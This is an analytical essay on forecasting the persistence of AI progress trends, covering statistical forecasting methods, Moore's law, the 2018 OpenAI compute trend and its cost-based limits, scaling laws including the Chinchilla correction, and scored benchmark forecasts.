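Some records of revised forecasts do point to a mistake. Suppose a commentator said in 2017 that there was a 70% chance of rapid progress ending within two years, and repeated that forecast in 2019, 2021 and 2023. If the boom was still going in 2025, the predicted end would have failed to arrive four times in a row. Had the 70% been right each time, the chance of this would have been 0.3⁴, or under 1%. Someone using Gott's formula would also have kept moving the expected end later, but in 2017 they would have given the boom a 5/13 chance, or 38%, of lasting until 2025.

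How much more progress a forecaster should expect after a long run depends on how they think trends end. The middle row of the table is based on a 10% chance each year that the trend ends, regardless of its age. The bottom row is based on such trends having total lifespans spread evenly between 0 and 20 years.

| Belief about how such trends end | At age 5, chance of 9 more years | At age 14, chance of 9 more years |
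|---|---|---|
| No known time scale (Gott's formula) | 36% | 61% |
| Constant risk of 10% a year | 39% | 39% |
| Lives spread evenly from 0 to 20 years | 40% | 0% |

These beliefs led to nearly the same forecast in 2017 but very different ones in 2026. In every row, the trend's survival to 2026 moves its expected end later, so a later date alone doesn't show which belief a forecaster holds. Survival lengthens the expected *remaining* life only in the top row.

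Gott's formula also follows from a constant yearly risk if the forecaster doesn't know what the risk is. Call the risk *λ* and treat all values as equally plausible at the start. A high risk makes long survival unlikely, so after *T* years the plausibility of each value has fallen in proportion to e^(−λT). Averaging the chance of *y* more years over these values gives

∫ T e^(−λT) × e^(−λy) dλ = T / (T + y)

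A trend's survival can be evidence that its risk of ending was probably low all along, even though surviving doesn't make the trend any stronger. The forecaster's estimated chance that it ends within the next year therefore falls from 1/6 at age five to 1/15 at age fourteen.

### Testing a record of revisions

A single wrong forecast proves little, but a series of revisions is more informative. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) derives a test from the martingale property that compares how much a forecaster's beliefs move with how much their uncertainty falls. The test can be applied without knowing what the right forecast was.

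If a forecaster gives an event probability *π*, the uncertainty is π(1 − π), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in *π*. If the forecaster updates rationally, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty. No uncertainty is left once the outcome is known, so the expected movement over the whole series of forecasts equals the uncertainty at the start.

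For the AlexNet example, with a forecast in 2017, another in 2021 and the outcome in 2026, there are three possible histories.

| History | Chance in 2017 | Probabilities of lasting to 2026 | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ends before 2021 | 44% | 36%, then 0% | 0.128 |
| Survives to 2021, ends before 2026 | 20% | 36%, 64%, then 0% | 0.495 |
| Lasts to 2026 | 36% | 36%, 64%, then 100% | 0.209 |

The average movement, weighted by probability, is 0.23, the same as the initial uncertainty of 5/14 × 9/14. Over many questions, a forecaster whose movement averages far more than their initial uncertainty is changing their mind too much for what they learn, while one whose movement averages far less is reaching confident answers with too little revision.

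A single series of forecasts is rarely enough to show that a forecaster is irrational. Starting from 50%, where uncertainty is 0.25, a rational forecaster has at most a 5% chance of a total movement above 5, and Augenblick and Rabin lower that threshold to 2.69. Reaching even 2.69 would take about eight swings between 20% and 80%. The test is more useful on large collections of forecasts. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than three thousand forecasters, who gave probabilities for nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found 20% more movement than reduction in uncertainty. In prices from the betting exchange Betfair, movement and uncertainty reduction were close to equal after Augenblick and Rabin removed rapid fluctuations that looked like trading noise.

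The test can't be applied to many published AI timelines, because they give expected dates and the test requires the probability of a fixed event, such as AGI by 2030. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any series of expected values, however wild, could come from a rational forecaster facing some set of possible outcomes. The test is also poor at detecting drift. Suppose a forecaster starts at 10%, raises the figure by ten points a year and reaches 100% after nine revisions. The movement is 9 × 0.01, or 0.09, and the initial uncertainty is 0.1 × 0.9, also 0.09. Because the two are equal, the forecaster passes, even though every revision went the same way. Augenblick and Rabin say that other tests are better at detecting drift towards one outcome. The simplest is to gather many such forecasts and count how often the events given a 10% chance happened.

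### Extrapolating a pace with an error margin

Gott's formula treats a trend as either continuing or over, but technologies speed up and slow down gradually. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) forecast the pace of progress and, more usefully, how large the forecast's error is likely to be.

They work with *y*, the logarithm of a technology's cost, so that steady exponential improvement is a straight line. Each year the logarithm changes by a fixed amount *μ*, called the drift, plus a random shock *n*:

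y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

This is a random walk with drift. In an ordinary trend line a bad year is a temporary departure, and costs are expected to return to the line. In a random walk they carry on from wherever the bad year left them, so shocks accumulate. To forecast *τ* years ahead, Farmer and Lafond take the average yearly change over the past *m* years and add it *τ* times to the latest value. If *K* is the typical size of a yearly shock, the expected squared error, in units of K², is

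(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The *τ* term inside the brackets comes from future shocks, which would occur even if the forecaster knew the drift exactly. The *τ*²/*m* term comes from misjudging the drift, an error that repeats every year. It is the larger term when the forecast covers more years than the data. The factor in front accounts for the need to estimate *K* as well. Taking the square root gives the typical error, in multiples of one year's shock.

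| Years ahead | With 5 past changes | With 16 past changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 4.3 |
| 20 | 14.1 | 7.2 |

Farmer and Lafond tested the method on 53 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to beer and dozens of industrial chemicals. From each past year, they forecast costs up to 20 years ahead using only the last five yearly changes, which gave 6,391 forecasts. The errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, because years of fast improvement tend to follow one another. With one extra parameter for this, the predicted errors closely matched the actual ones. Longer records gave better forecasts. Beyond about eleven years, progress appeared slightly slower than forecast, though few technologies had records long enough to test this.

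The cost of transistors, for example, fell by about 0.50 a year in natural logarithms, with a typical shock of 0.24. A ten-year forecast based on five yearly changes would be a 148-fold fall, with a typical error of a factor of six in either direction. Under the full model, the same figures give about an 11% chance that the average pace over those ten years is less than half the past pace.

That view of persistence is more optimistic than Gott's, partly because of how Farmer and Lafond chose their data. They began with 66 technologies and dropped the 13 that had no statistically significant improvement over the whole record, including nuclear electricity. A forecaster in the past couldn't have known which ones to drop, and a technology that improved for a few years and then stalled was more likely to be among them. Their data also measure costs, while AI capability is mostly measured by test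 results, and in 2017 AI had no long series on one scale. The method still gives forecasters a sensible default, which is to expect the recent pace to continue, with a margin of error that widens quickly once the forecast period is longer than the record.

Farmer and Lafond predict cost from the passage of time alone. Wright's law instead predicts it from the total quantity produced, so improvement slows if production stops growing. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared the two methods and found that Wright's law forecast only slightly better. When one made a large error, the other usually did too. If production grows exponentially, so does the total produced, and the two methods give the same forecast. A smooth past trend therefore can't show whether time or production drives it. The difference would matter for AI if spending on it stopped growing.

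### Exponential growth or the start of an S-curve

Sceptics often say that every exponential turns out to be an S-curve, in which growth starts fast and then levels off at a ceiling. This is probably true, but it gives no date. The standard S-curve is the logistic

x(t) = L / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

where *L* is the ceiling, *r* the early growth rate and *t₀* the time when *x* reaches half the ceiling. Well before *t₀* the 1 in the denominator is negligible, and the curve is almost exactly the exponential L × e^(r(t − t₀)). When *x* has reached a share *s* of its ceiling, it lies below that exponential by the same share *s*, and its doubling time is the original one divided by 1 − s. The table uses an early doubling time of seven months.

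| Share of ceiling reached | Shortfall from the exponential | Current doubling time | Time left until half the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 7.1 months | 46 months |
| 10% | 10% | 7.8 months | 22 months |
| 25% | 25% | 9.3 months | 11 months |
| 50% | 50% | 14 months | none |

When the curve reaches 10% of the ceiling, less than two years before the doubling time reaches 14 months, it is only 10% below the exponential. Measurements of AI capability are much less precise than that. For example, the interval for one model's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. By the time a forecaster can detect the slowdown, much of it has already happened.

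Better measurement would be of limited help, because early data barely constrain *L*. They determine the growth rate and the starting height, but many combinations of *L* and *t₀* give the same starting height. A ceiling one hundred times higher delays the halfway point by only 6.6 doublings, or just under four years. Even a rough estimate of the ceiling, based on the physics or economics of the inputs, would therefore give a fairly good date for the slowdown.

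Progress in a whole field can outlast many S-curves, because engineers may start on a new method as an old one levels off. A forecaster who correctly sees that one method is near its ceiling still has to judge whether another is coming.

### Moore's law as a precedent

Moore's law is the best-documented case of people trying to judge how long an exponential would last. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, Gordon Moore, then research director at Fairchild Semiconductor, drew a line through five points for the years 1959 to 1964 (Brooks counts four). They showed the number of components per chip that minimized the cost per component, and that number was doubling every year. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) saw no reason for the rate to change much for at least ten years, which would mean 65,000 components per chip by 1975.

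Gott's formula would have given a six-year-old trend a 6/16 chance, or 38%, of lasting that decade. Moore knew more than the trend's age. Manufacturers could already place transistors two-thousandths of an inch apart, close enough to fit 65,000 components into about a quarter of a square inch, so his forecast needed larger chips and fewer defects but no new science. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Better, Cheaper Chips*, there were nine doublings in the ten years, one fewer than he had forecast.

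In 1975 Moore revised the law. Part of the earlier growth had come from packing components together more cleverly, and Moore (1975) estimated that this could contribute at most another factor of four. He predicted that the doubling time would lengthen to about two years by the end of the decade. In *Keynote Transcript*, a speech to chip designers, Moore (2003) says he had expected yearly doubling to continue for five more years before the slowdown, because of a new kind of memory chip he had seen in the laboratory. That memory failed commercially, and the slowdown came at once, to nearly the pace he had predicted from his analysis of causes.

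The pace of Moore's law halved when its doubling time went from one year to two, and Mollick (2006) finds the law's reputation for reliability odd for this reason. By a strict definition of persistence, the 1965 trend lasted about as long as Moore had said it would, and a slower one then ran for decades. A newcomer deciding whether to keep learning new methods would have cared more that progress continued for decades than that it had slowed.

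Moore also misjudged several physical limits. He remembered thinking that chip features could not get much smaller than about one micron, a couple of wavelengths of visible light, because it is hard to print anything finer than the wavelength of the light used. When manufacturers moved to ultraviolet light, he thought the limit might be a quarter of a micron. By 2003 they were producing chips on a 90-nanometre process, less than a tenth of a micron. He had expected shrinking to slow, but the time between generations of chips had fallen from three years to two. By then so many people had announced the end of Moore's law that *Moore's Law* (Hutcheson, 2003), a keynote to the chip industry, took the exaggerated reports of the law's death as its theme.

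These failed predictions of the end of Moore's law are weak evidence that limits don't matter. Engineers worked around each predicted limit partly because the industry had adopted the law as a target. The Computer History Museum calls the law a self-fulfilling prophecy because companies pressed their staff for the breakthroughs needed to stay on schedule. Trends without a wealthy industry committed to them may not last as long.

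Limits did slow some of the improvements people associated with Moore's law. In the same 2003 speech, Moore warned about power consumption. For decades, transistors had used proportionately less power as they shrank, so designers could pack them more densely without overheating the chip. That stopped around 2005. Computations per joule had doubled about every 1.57 years since the 1950s, but after 2000 they doubled about every 2.6 years. The gain over a decade fell from about 83-fold to about 14-fold, even as the number of transistors on a chip kept growing.

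## 2018 to 2022: calculations of when growth in computing would become unaffordable

By 2018 the computing used to train the largest AI systems was growing much faster than chips were improving, and developers made up the difference by buying more chips. Forecasters could therefore base their predictions on spending, which was a better guide than how long the boom had already lasted. They could estimate the most anyone would spend on training one system and when the trend would reach that amount.

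### OpenAI's measurement

The data came from OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), by Dario Amodei, Danny Hernandez and colleagues. They estimated the training compute of 15 well-known systems, from AlexNet (2012) to AlphaGo Zero (2017), which learned Go entirely by playing against itself. They measured compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work a computer performing 10¹⁵ operations a second does in a day, or about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

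When a paper described its network in enough detail, OpenAI's "AI and Compute" (2018) counted the operations used in training. Otherwise it multiplied the number of chips by their peak speed, the days of training and the assumed fraction of that speed in use, usually a third. For AlexNet, the direct count gives 0.0054 petaflop/s-days, and the second method, based on two graphics chips running for five to six days, gives 0.0058. "AI and Compute" aimed to be right within a factor of two or three, which is a small error compared with the more than 300,000-fold growth in compute it found between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero.

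That is about 18 doublings in a little over five years, or one every 3.4 months. Moore's law, with a two-year doubling time, would have given a sevenfold increase. At a doubling time of 3.4 months, computing grows by a factor of 2^(12/3.4), or about 11.5, each year and about 1,500 in three years. If a training run cost $10 million and computing prices stayed the same, a run that kept up with this growth would cost about $15 billion three years later.

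OpenAI accepted that cost would eventually limit the trend but thought it could continue for several more years. The largest runs used hardware that cost only a few million dollars to buy, while the world spent about a trillion dollars a year on hardware. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that the company expected the trend to continue for five years with existing kinds of hardware.

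In 2019 OpenAI extended the data back to 1959. Until 2012, training compute had doubled about every two years, and the AI winters had little effect on this growth, so it was already doubtful that compute would rise and fall with the field's fortunes.

### Carey's spending limits

Ryan Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, a guest post for AI Impacts, calculated when the trend would run out of money. His method amounts to this formula:

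years left = log₁₀(spending limit / present cost) / (g − p)

Here *g* is the number of tenfold increases in compute each year, and *p* is the number of tenfold falls in its price each year. Carey used a doubling time of 3.5 months, the figure OpenAI originally gave, as preserved by AI Impacts. That makes *g* about 1.03. Prices had fallen tenfold every 4 years over the long run and every 12 years more recently, so *p* was between 0.08 and 0.25. He put the present cost at $10 million, a rough estimate for AlphaGo Zero including preliminary experiments.

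| Who pays | Spending limit | Basis for the limit | Years left from July 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large technology company | $20 billion | Yearly research budget of Amazon or Google | 3.5 to 4.5 |
| The US government | $200 billion | 1% of GDP, as for the Manhattan Project at its peak | 5 to 6 |
| The US government, with computing 1,000 times cheaper than expected | $200 billion | The same, plus a breakthrough in specialised chips | About 8 to 10 |

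Carey made a small error in his notes, entering 0.97 years per tenfold increase as 0.97 tenfold increases per year. With the correct rate, a company reaches its limit in 3.5 to 4.2 years, rather than his 3.7 to 4.6.

Raising the spending limit tenfold delays the end of the trend by only about a year, because the trend multiplies spending nearly tenfold every year. People who disagreed widely about how much a government would pay could therefore still roughly agree on when the trend would end. Carey also presented his dates as upper limits, since the trend could stop sooner if AI research proved less profitable than investors hoped.

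However, Carey thought the trend might reach enough compute for general intelligence before private money ran out, given an algorithm as efficient as the brain's, which nobody had. By a middle estimate of the brain's computing power, simulating a human brain for 18 years would take about seven million petaflop/s-days. The trend would reach that amount within 3.5 years.

### Garfinkel's pessimistic reading

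OpenAI presented the growth in compute as a reason to prepare for much more capable systems, and Brockman used it to argue that AGI might be near. Ben Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, argued that the same data could support the opposite conclusion. If compute had been growing faster than people realised, he reasoned, they had overestimated both how much progress each increase produced and how long the growth could last.

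Someone in 2017 who believed that training compute had followed Moore's law would have credited the progress from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero to fewer than three doublings, when it had taken 18. Each doubling had therefore produced about a seventh as much progress as they thought. If compute was the only driver of progress and its doubling time later returned to two years, progress would slow to about a seventh of its previous pace.

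Garfinkel regarded this as the normal way to read such data. In drug development, for example, research spending has grown exponentially while the output of new drugs has stayed roughly steady, and people in that industry treat this as a problem. He allowed that faster growth in compute would bring powerful systems sooner if AI needed some threshold amount of compute to match the brain and the trend would reach it before the money ran out. But he doubted that anyone could make a convincing case for such a threshold.

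His argument about returns was sound, but his forecast also assumed that compute was a main driver of progress, a claim he took from OpenAI, and that growth in compute would slow a lot. The data from 2012 to 2017 couldn't show how fast compute would grow afterwards.

### Lohn and Musser's dates

By January 2022 the trend had supposedly run for almost four more years. Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), projected the cost of continuing it, using the advertised price of Google's specialised AI chips, about $450 per petaflop/s-day. At that price, training GPT-3, which took roughly 3,600 petaflop/s-days, would cost $1.65 million if the chips always ran at full speed, though a more realistic estimate was $4.6 million. On the trend line, a model at the end of 2021 would need just over a million petaflop/s-days.

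| Cost of the largest run if the trend continued | Comparable cost | Date |
|---|---|---|
| $3.5 billion | National Ignition Facility, a US laser fusion laboratory | October 2022 |
| $13.25 billion | The search for the Higgs boson | May 2023 |
| About $450 billion | A year of the Apollo programme, as a share of today's GDP | October 2024 |
| More than US GDP | The entire US economy | June 2026 |

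These dates assume constant prices, but falling prices would delay them only slightly. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubled every four years, the cost of a run would pass US GDP in November 2026, five months later than at constant prices. If it doubled every two years, the date would be May 2027.

Lohn and Musser also estimated that data centres received about 35 million AI chips a year. If the trend continued, by the end of 2025 a single model would need every such chip in the world for three years. Even if the supply was ten times larger than they estimated, that point would come only a year later. Coordinating so many chips was also a problem. Each copy of Megatron-Turing NLG, a language model with 530 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), occupied 280 chips. Passing results among thousands of chips could cause congestion, which Lohn and Musser thought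 was arguably the main obstacle to larger models.

They concluded that the trend would break within two or three years and might already have broken. GPT-3 was below the trend line, and a planned trillion-parameter model would have been a year behind it. Progress would then have to come from better algorithms and hardware, and from systems designed for particular uses. Their example was AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which needed only 16 of Google's training chips for a few weeks. They advised governments to develop and attract researchers instead of just trying to outspend rivals on computing.

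### How the forecasts did

Training compute for the largest models stopped doubling every 3.4 months earlier than any of the cost calculations implied it would have to. In 2024 Epoch AI studied models that were among the ten largest by training compute when they came out. It found that growth had slowed to 4.2 times a year in about 2018 (80% interval October 2016 to August 2019), so the trend may already have been ending when OpenAI published it. GPT-3 came out 31 months after AlphaGo Zero and used only about twice as much compute, whereas doubling every 3.4 months would have meant more than 500 times as much.

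The next table compares actual costs with the trend, interpolating between the dates that Lohn and Musser calculated. The figure for GPT-4 comes from *Scaling AI* (Lohn, 2023), and the figure for Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, comes from Epoch AI.

| Model | Cost on the 3.4-month trend | Estimated actual cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, May 2020 | $9.4 million | $4.6 million |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | About $9 billion | About $100 million |
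| Grok 4, July 2025 | About $2.8 trillion | About $490 million |

Brockman's forecast was far too high. Five more years of the trend would have multiplied AlphaGo Zero's compute by about 200,000, but GPT-4 used only about 125 times as much as AlphaGo Zero. Carey, Garfinkel, and Lohn and Musser were right that the trend could not last. Lohn and Musser were also right to suspect that it had already ended, and to expect compute to keep growing, but more slowly.

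These calculations gave a latest possible date for the trend to end, but it ended years earlier, for a reason other than becoming unaffordable. Carey's limit of $20 billion for a private company is about 40 times the cost of Grok 4. Dror Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch's cost estimates, and in July 2026 the most expensive known run still cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

Total spending by AI companies, however, rose far above what Carey had imagined for one experiment. Anthropic, which did not exist when he wrote, spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. At that rate it would spend almost twice Carey's limit in a year, though the money pays for experiments, many training runs and serving customers rather than all going into one model.

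Lohn and Musser were less successful in forecasting where progress would come from. They suggested that GPT-4 had been slow to arrive because OpenAI had turned from larger models to products such as Codex, a program that writes code. But GPT-4 came out 14 months after their report, trained with nearly 70 times as much compute as GPT-3. They had estimated that a model with a hundred times GPT-3's parameters would need 450,000 petaflop/s-days of compute and cost $200 million, both about twice the actual figures for GPT-4. Large companies could easily afford a run that size, and the slower trend easily allowed for it.

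### Why the trend was so steep

Epoch tentatively suggests that developers were catching up. In the early 2010s they trained small networks on a few chips, although much more computing was available. Once they saw that larger networks worked better, they could expand quickly using existing chips. Growth slowed beyond about 10²² FLOP because they then needed large dedicated clusters and better hardware.

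OpenAI's history of the period fits this explanation. From 2012 to 2014 most of the systems used one to eight graphics chips, and from 2014 to 2016 they used 10 to 100. New ways of dividing the work among chips then allowed larger runs. Developers could go from eight chips to a hundred by buying more and programming them to work together, but going from ten thousand to a million requires new buildings and power supplies. The measurement was reasonable, since a sample of 31 systems from the same years gives a similar doubling time of 3.7 months. But forecasters were wrong to extend it to years in which catching up was no longer possible.

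Language models later followed the same pattern. Epoch found that the compute of the ten largest language models grew especially fast until about mid-2020, when they reached the size of the largest AI systems of any kind. After that, it grew about fivefold a year.

AlphaGo Zero also made the original trend look steeper. It was an unusual case because most of its compute went into generating games for it to learn from. It also came at the end of OpenAI's data, where a single point has the most influence on the slope. Compute grew by a factor of less than 3 a year from AlphaGo Zero to Grok 4, but by a factor of about 4.2 a year from GPT-3 to Grok 4. Epoch leaves out AlphaGo Zero and a related system, AlphaGo Master, when it estimates the slowdown, because including them makes later growth look slower.

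### Why capability progress continued

No common scale covers both the years before 2018 and the years after, so nobody can say exactly how the pace of capability progress changed when growth in compute slowed. Progress clearly didn't collapse, since GPT-3 and GPT-4 came later. Part of the reason is that compute growth slowed less than it seems to have. If multiplying compute by a given factor always adds the same amount of capability, as in Ho and colleagues' formula, growth rates should be compared by their logarithms. On that basis, slowing from 11.5 times a year to 5 times a year cuts the contribution of compute by about a third. Garfinkel's argument depended on a fall back to Moore's law, which would have cut it by about 86%.

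Investors kept growth well above that level. The November 2026 edition of Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and that training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year. Most of the increase in compute therefore came from higher spending, as Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* also concludes. The larger models attracted paying customers, which gave investors a reason to continue that the forecasters of 2018 could only guess at.

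Better algorithms accounted for much of the remaining difference. Lohn and Musser reported that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 25-fold between 2012 and 2018, or about 1.7-fold a year. For more recent systems, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024), a Washington think tank, reported that efficiency doubled every eight to nine months, or grew about 2.7-fold a year. Multiplying growth in compute by growth in algorithmic efficiency gives growth in effective compute, the amount of compute older methods would have needed for the same result.

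- From 2012 to 2018: 11.5 × 1.7, or about 20 times a year.
- In the later period: 5 × 2.7, or about 13 times a year.

On a logarithmic scale, the second rate is only about 13% lower than the first. The comparison is rough, because the earlier efficiency figure is for image recognition and the later one is mainly for language models, but it shows how growth in raw compute could slow markedly while progress barely slowed. Lohn and Musser had considered this possibility. They thought algorithms would have to improve faster than before to offset slower growth in compute, and doubted that the improvement would offset it fully.

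Some important advances need little compute. OpenAI's post gives the 2017 transformer paper as an example, at 0.089 petaflop/s-days, about 1/20,000 of AlphaGo Zero's total. A forecaster who tracked only the largest training runs would have missed the transformer, the design behind most of the progress that followed.

In December 2023, Lohn still expected diminishing returns. From OpenAI's data on a set of programming problems, he estimated that a $10 million model would solve about 64%, a $100 million model 74% and a $1 trillion model 91%. A system that used GPT-4 more cleverly already held the record, at 94.4%. His percentages make the returns look worse than they are because scores cannot exceed 100%. On his curve, the share of problems that the model fails drops by roughly a quarter with every tenfold increase in spending. He also observed that the gaps between GPT models had doubled each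 time, from 250 days to 500 to 1,000. GPT-5 broke that pattern, arriving about 880 days after GPT-4.

More recently, AI progress has sped up without faster growth in training compute. Epoch's index of the best models' capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, against 6 points a year for models without that kind of training. Training compute kept growing about five times a year over that period. Compute growth alone was a poor guide to the pace of progress, both when compute growth was slowing and when it was steady.

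### What the episode cannot settle

AI capabilities can continue to improve after a trend in one input ends, because developers can turn to other inputs. Compute still matters, though. Its growth has slowed from very fast to fast, and nobody has yet seen what happens when it stops. In the same 2024 study, Epoch attributed about two-thirds of a decade's gains in language model performance to larger scale, so the share from algorithms is far too small for them to replace compute entirely.

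Progress in algorithms may also depend on compute, because researchers find better methods partly by running experiments. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for research and training in 2025, according to Epoch AI. If a shortage of chips or money reduced the compute available for this work, algorithms might improve more slowly too, and so fail to make up for the shortfall.

Companies also have less room to increase spending than they did in 2018, when the largest training run cost about a hundred-thousandth of what the world spent on hardware each year. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that capital spending by the largest cloud companies will reach $770 billion in 2026 and pass $1 trillion in 2027, so these companies cannot multiply their budgets by a thousand again.

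With the later figures, Carey's calculation has the cost of the largest run reaching $20 billion in mid-2028, if it grows by a factor of 3.5 each year from Grok 4's $490 million. At that slower rate, a tenfold error in the limit moves the date by almost two years, instead of one. The date is also more sensitive to errors in the growth rate. If the cost grows by a factor of 2.5 each year, it reaches the limit in mid-2029.

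## 2020 to 2023: scaling laws and the first scored forecasts

Carey, Lohn and Musser calculated how long developers could afford more compute, but they had no reliable way to predict how much it would improve models. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI had proposed one for language models in January 2020, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They found that prediction error fell along smooth curves as model size, training data and compute increased. Some of these curves held over a more than ten-million-fold range. Researchers call such a fitted curve a scaling law. These laws gave people a measured reason to expect larger models to keep improving, where before they had only a run of successes.

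### What extra compute buys

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its *loss* is the average of −log p, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss is better, but it can't reach zero because nobody can predict ordinary text perfectly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the basic form of the law as

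L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

Here *C* can stand for compute, model size or amount of data. *L∞* is the loss that would remain however large *C* became, and researchers find *A* and *α* by fitting the curve to experiments. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Kaplan and colleagues estimated *α* at about 0.076 for model size and 0.095 for data. For compute they found about 0.05, using a formula without *L∞*. With that exponent, reducing the loss from L₁ to L₂ multiplies the compute needed by (L₁/L₂)^(1/0.05), or (L₁/L₂)²⁰.

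The table starts from a loss of 3. Its last column assumes compute grows fivefold a year, as it has for leading language models since 2020.

| Loss falls from | Compute multiplies by | Total increase | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 to 2.7 | 8 | 8 | 1.3 years |
| 2.7 to 2.4 | 11 | 87 | 1.5 years |
| 2.4 to 2.1 | 14 | 1,250 | 1.7 years |
| 2.1 to 1.8 | 22 | 27,000 | 1.9 years |

Under this law, reducing the loss by 10% always requires about eight times as much compute. Each further reduction of 0.3 requires a larger multiple, because 0.3 is a growing share of the remaining loss. If the loss had a floor, later reductions would require even more compute, because only the part above the floor can shrink.

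These steeply diminishing returns give pessimists a fair point, but the decline is gradual. As long as compute keeps growing exponentially, each step takes only a little longer than the one before, and nothing in the curve resembles the wall Marcus described in 2018. The law can't show how long anyone will keep paying for the compute, and *From Approximation to Emergence* treats it as a description only of the range researchers have tested, with no guarantee that it holds outside that range.

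### The correction of 2022

Kaplan and colleagues also worked out how to divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more training data, and they favoured the larger model. With ten times the compute, a developer following their advice would make the model about 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much data.

After training more than 400 models, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) concluded instead, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, that model size and data should grow at the same rate. Ten times the compute should therefore go into a model 3.2 times larger, trained on 3.2 times as much data. They attributed the earlier result partly to how Kaplan's team had planned its training runs, which distorted the results of the shorter ones.

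They tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on four times as much data as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion. The two used the same compute. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, more than seven percentage points above Gopher. The formula that Hoffmann's team fitted shows why, with *N* for parameters and *D* for tokens of data:

L = 1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28

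The formula gives a loss of 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla. Gopher's limited size accounts for 0.05 of its loss and its limited data for 0.25, so making it larger could have lowered the loss by at most 0.05. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) later reconstructed part of the data and found the reported margins of error on the formula's constants implausibly narrow, but the advice to scale size and data equally still held.

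After this episode, forecasters had two reasons to revise their predictions. Developers had found a large gain that needed no extra compute and that the 2020 curve had not included. They had also learned that they would need far more text than planned.

### From loss to ability

A scaling law predicts a model's average error, or loss, over a large body of text, but most people would rather know whether the model will pass an examination or repair a program. Going from Gopher to Chinchilla lowered the predicted loss by less than 3%, and nobody could have predicted the seven-point gain on MMLU from the loss curve.

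Part of the difficulty is that many tasks require several correct steps in a row, so a steady improvement in the steps looks like a sudden jump in the score. If a problem takes ten steps and a model gets each one right 80% of the time, it solves the problem 11% of the time. At 90% per step it succeeds 35% of the time, and at 95% per step it succeeds 60% of the time.

Some of a large model's task scores can be predicted from the results of smaller models. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute, and its success rate on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth. Scores on MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics problems published in 2021, were harder to predict. The best model at the time scored about 7%. The benchmark's creators found that accuracy rose very slowly with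 model size, and they expected that substantial progress would take better algorithms as well as scale. Forecasters therefore had to guess when those algorithms would arrive, however well they knew the scaling laws.

### Steinhardt's contest

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, wanted to collect such guesses in a form he could score. In August 2021 his research group opened a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays professional forecasters for accuracy. Participants gave probability distributions for the best score any system would achieve on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize fund, which came to about $20 per person per question across 60 to 70 people and four years.

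In an earlier attempt, the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned forecasts in 2019 from Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) describes these forecasts.

| Benchmark | Task | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | School and professional knowledge | 57.1% | 67.5% |
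| Something Something v2 | Recognising actions in video | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial version | Labelling images altered to fool the system | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results on MATH and MMLU fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. On MATH, models had nearly reached the 52% that forecasters expected for 2025. Steinhardt had thought the 2025 forecast was surprisingly high, and had said that a system solving more than half the problems would impress him.

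Low pay doesn't explain the error. Steinhardt separately paid Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record, about $2,500 to forecast MATH scores for 2026. By June 2022, models had already reached a score around the 75th percentile of that forecast.

However, the 2022 score for MATH depended on a single paper. Google published its Minerva model's 50.3% result on the day the forecasts came due, when the previous record was about 7%. If Google had waited until 1 July, Steinhardt would have scored the same 12.7% forecast as too optimistic. The forecasters' real mistake was in the later years and in the width of their intervals, which left almost no room for a jump of this kind.

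Chinchilla achieved the MMLU result. Gopher scored within a few points of the forecast, so most of the forecasters' error came from not anticipating the correction to the scaling laws.

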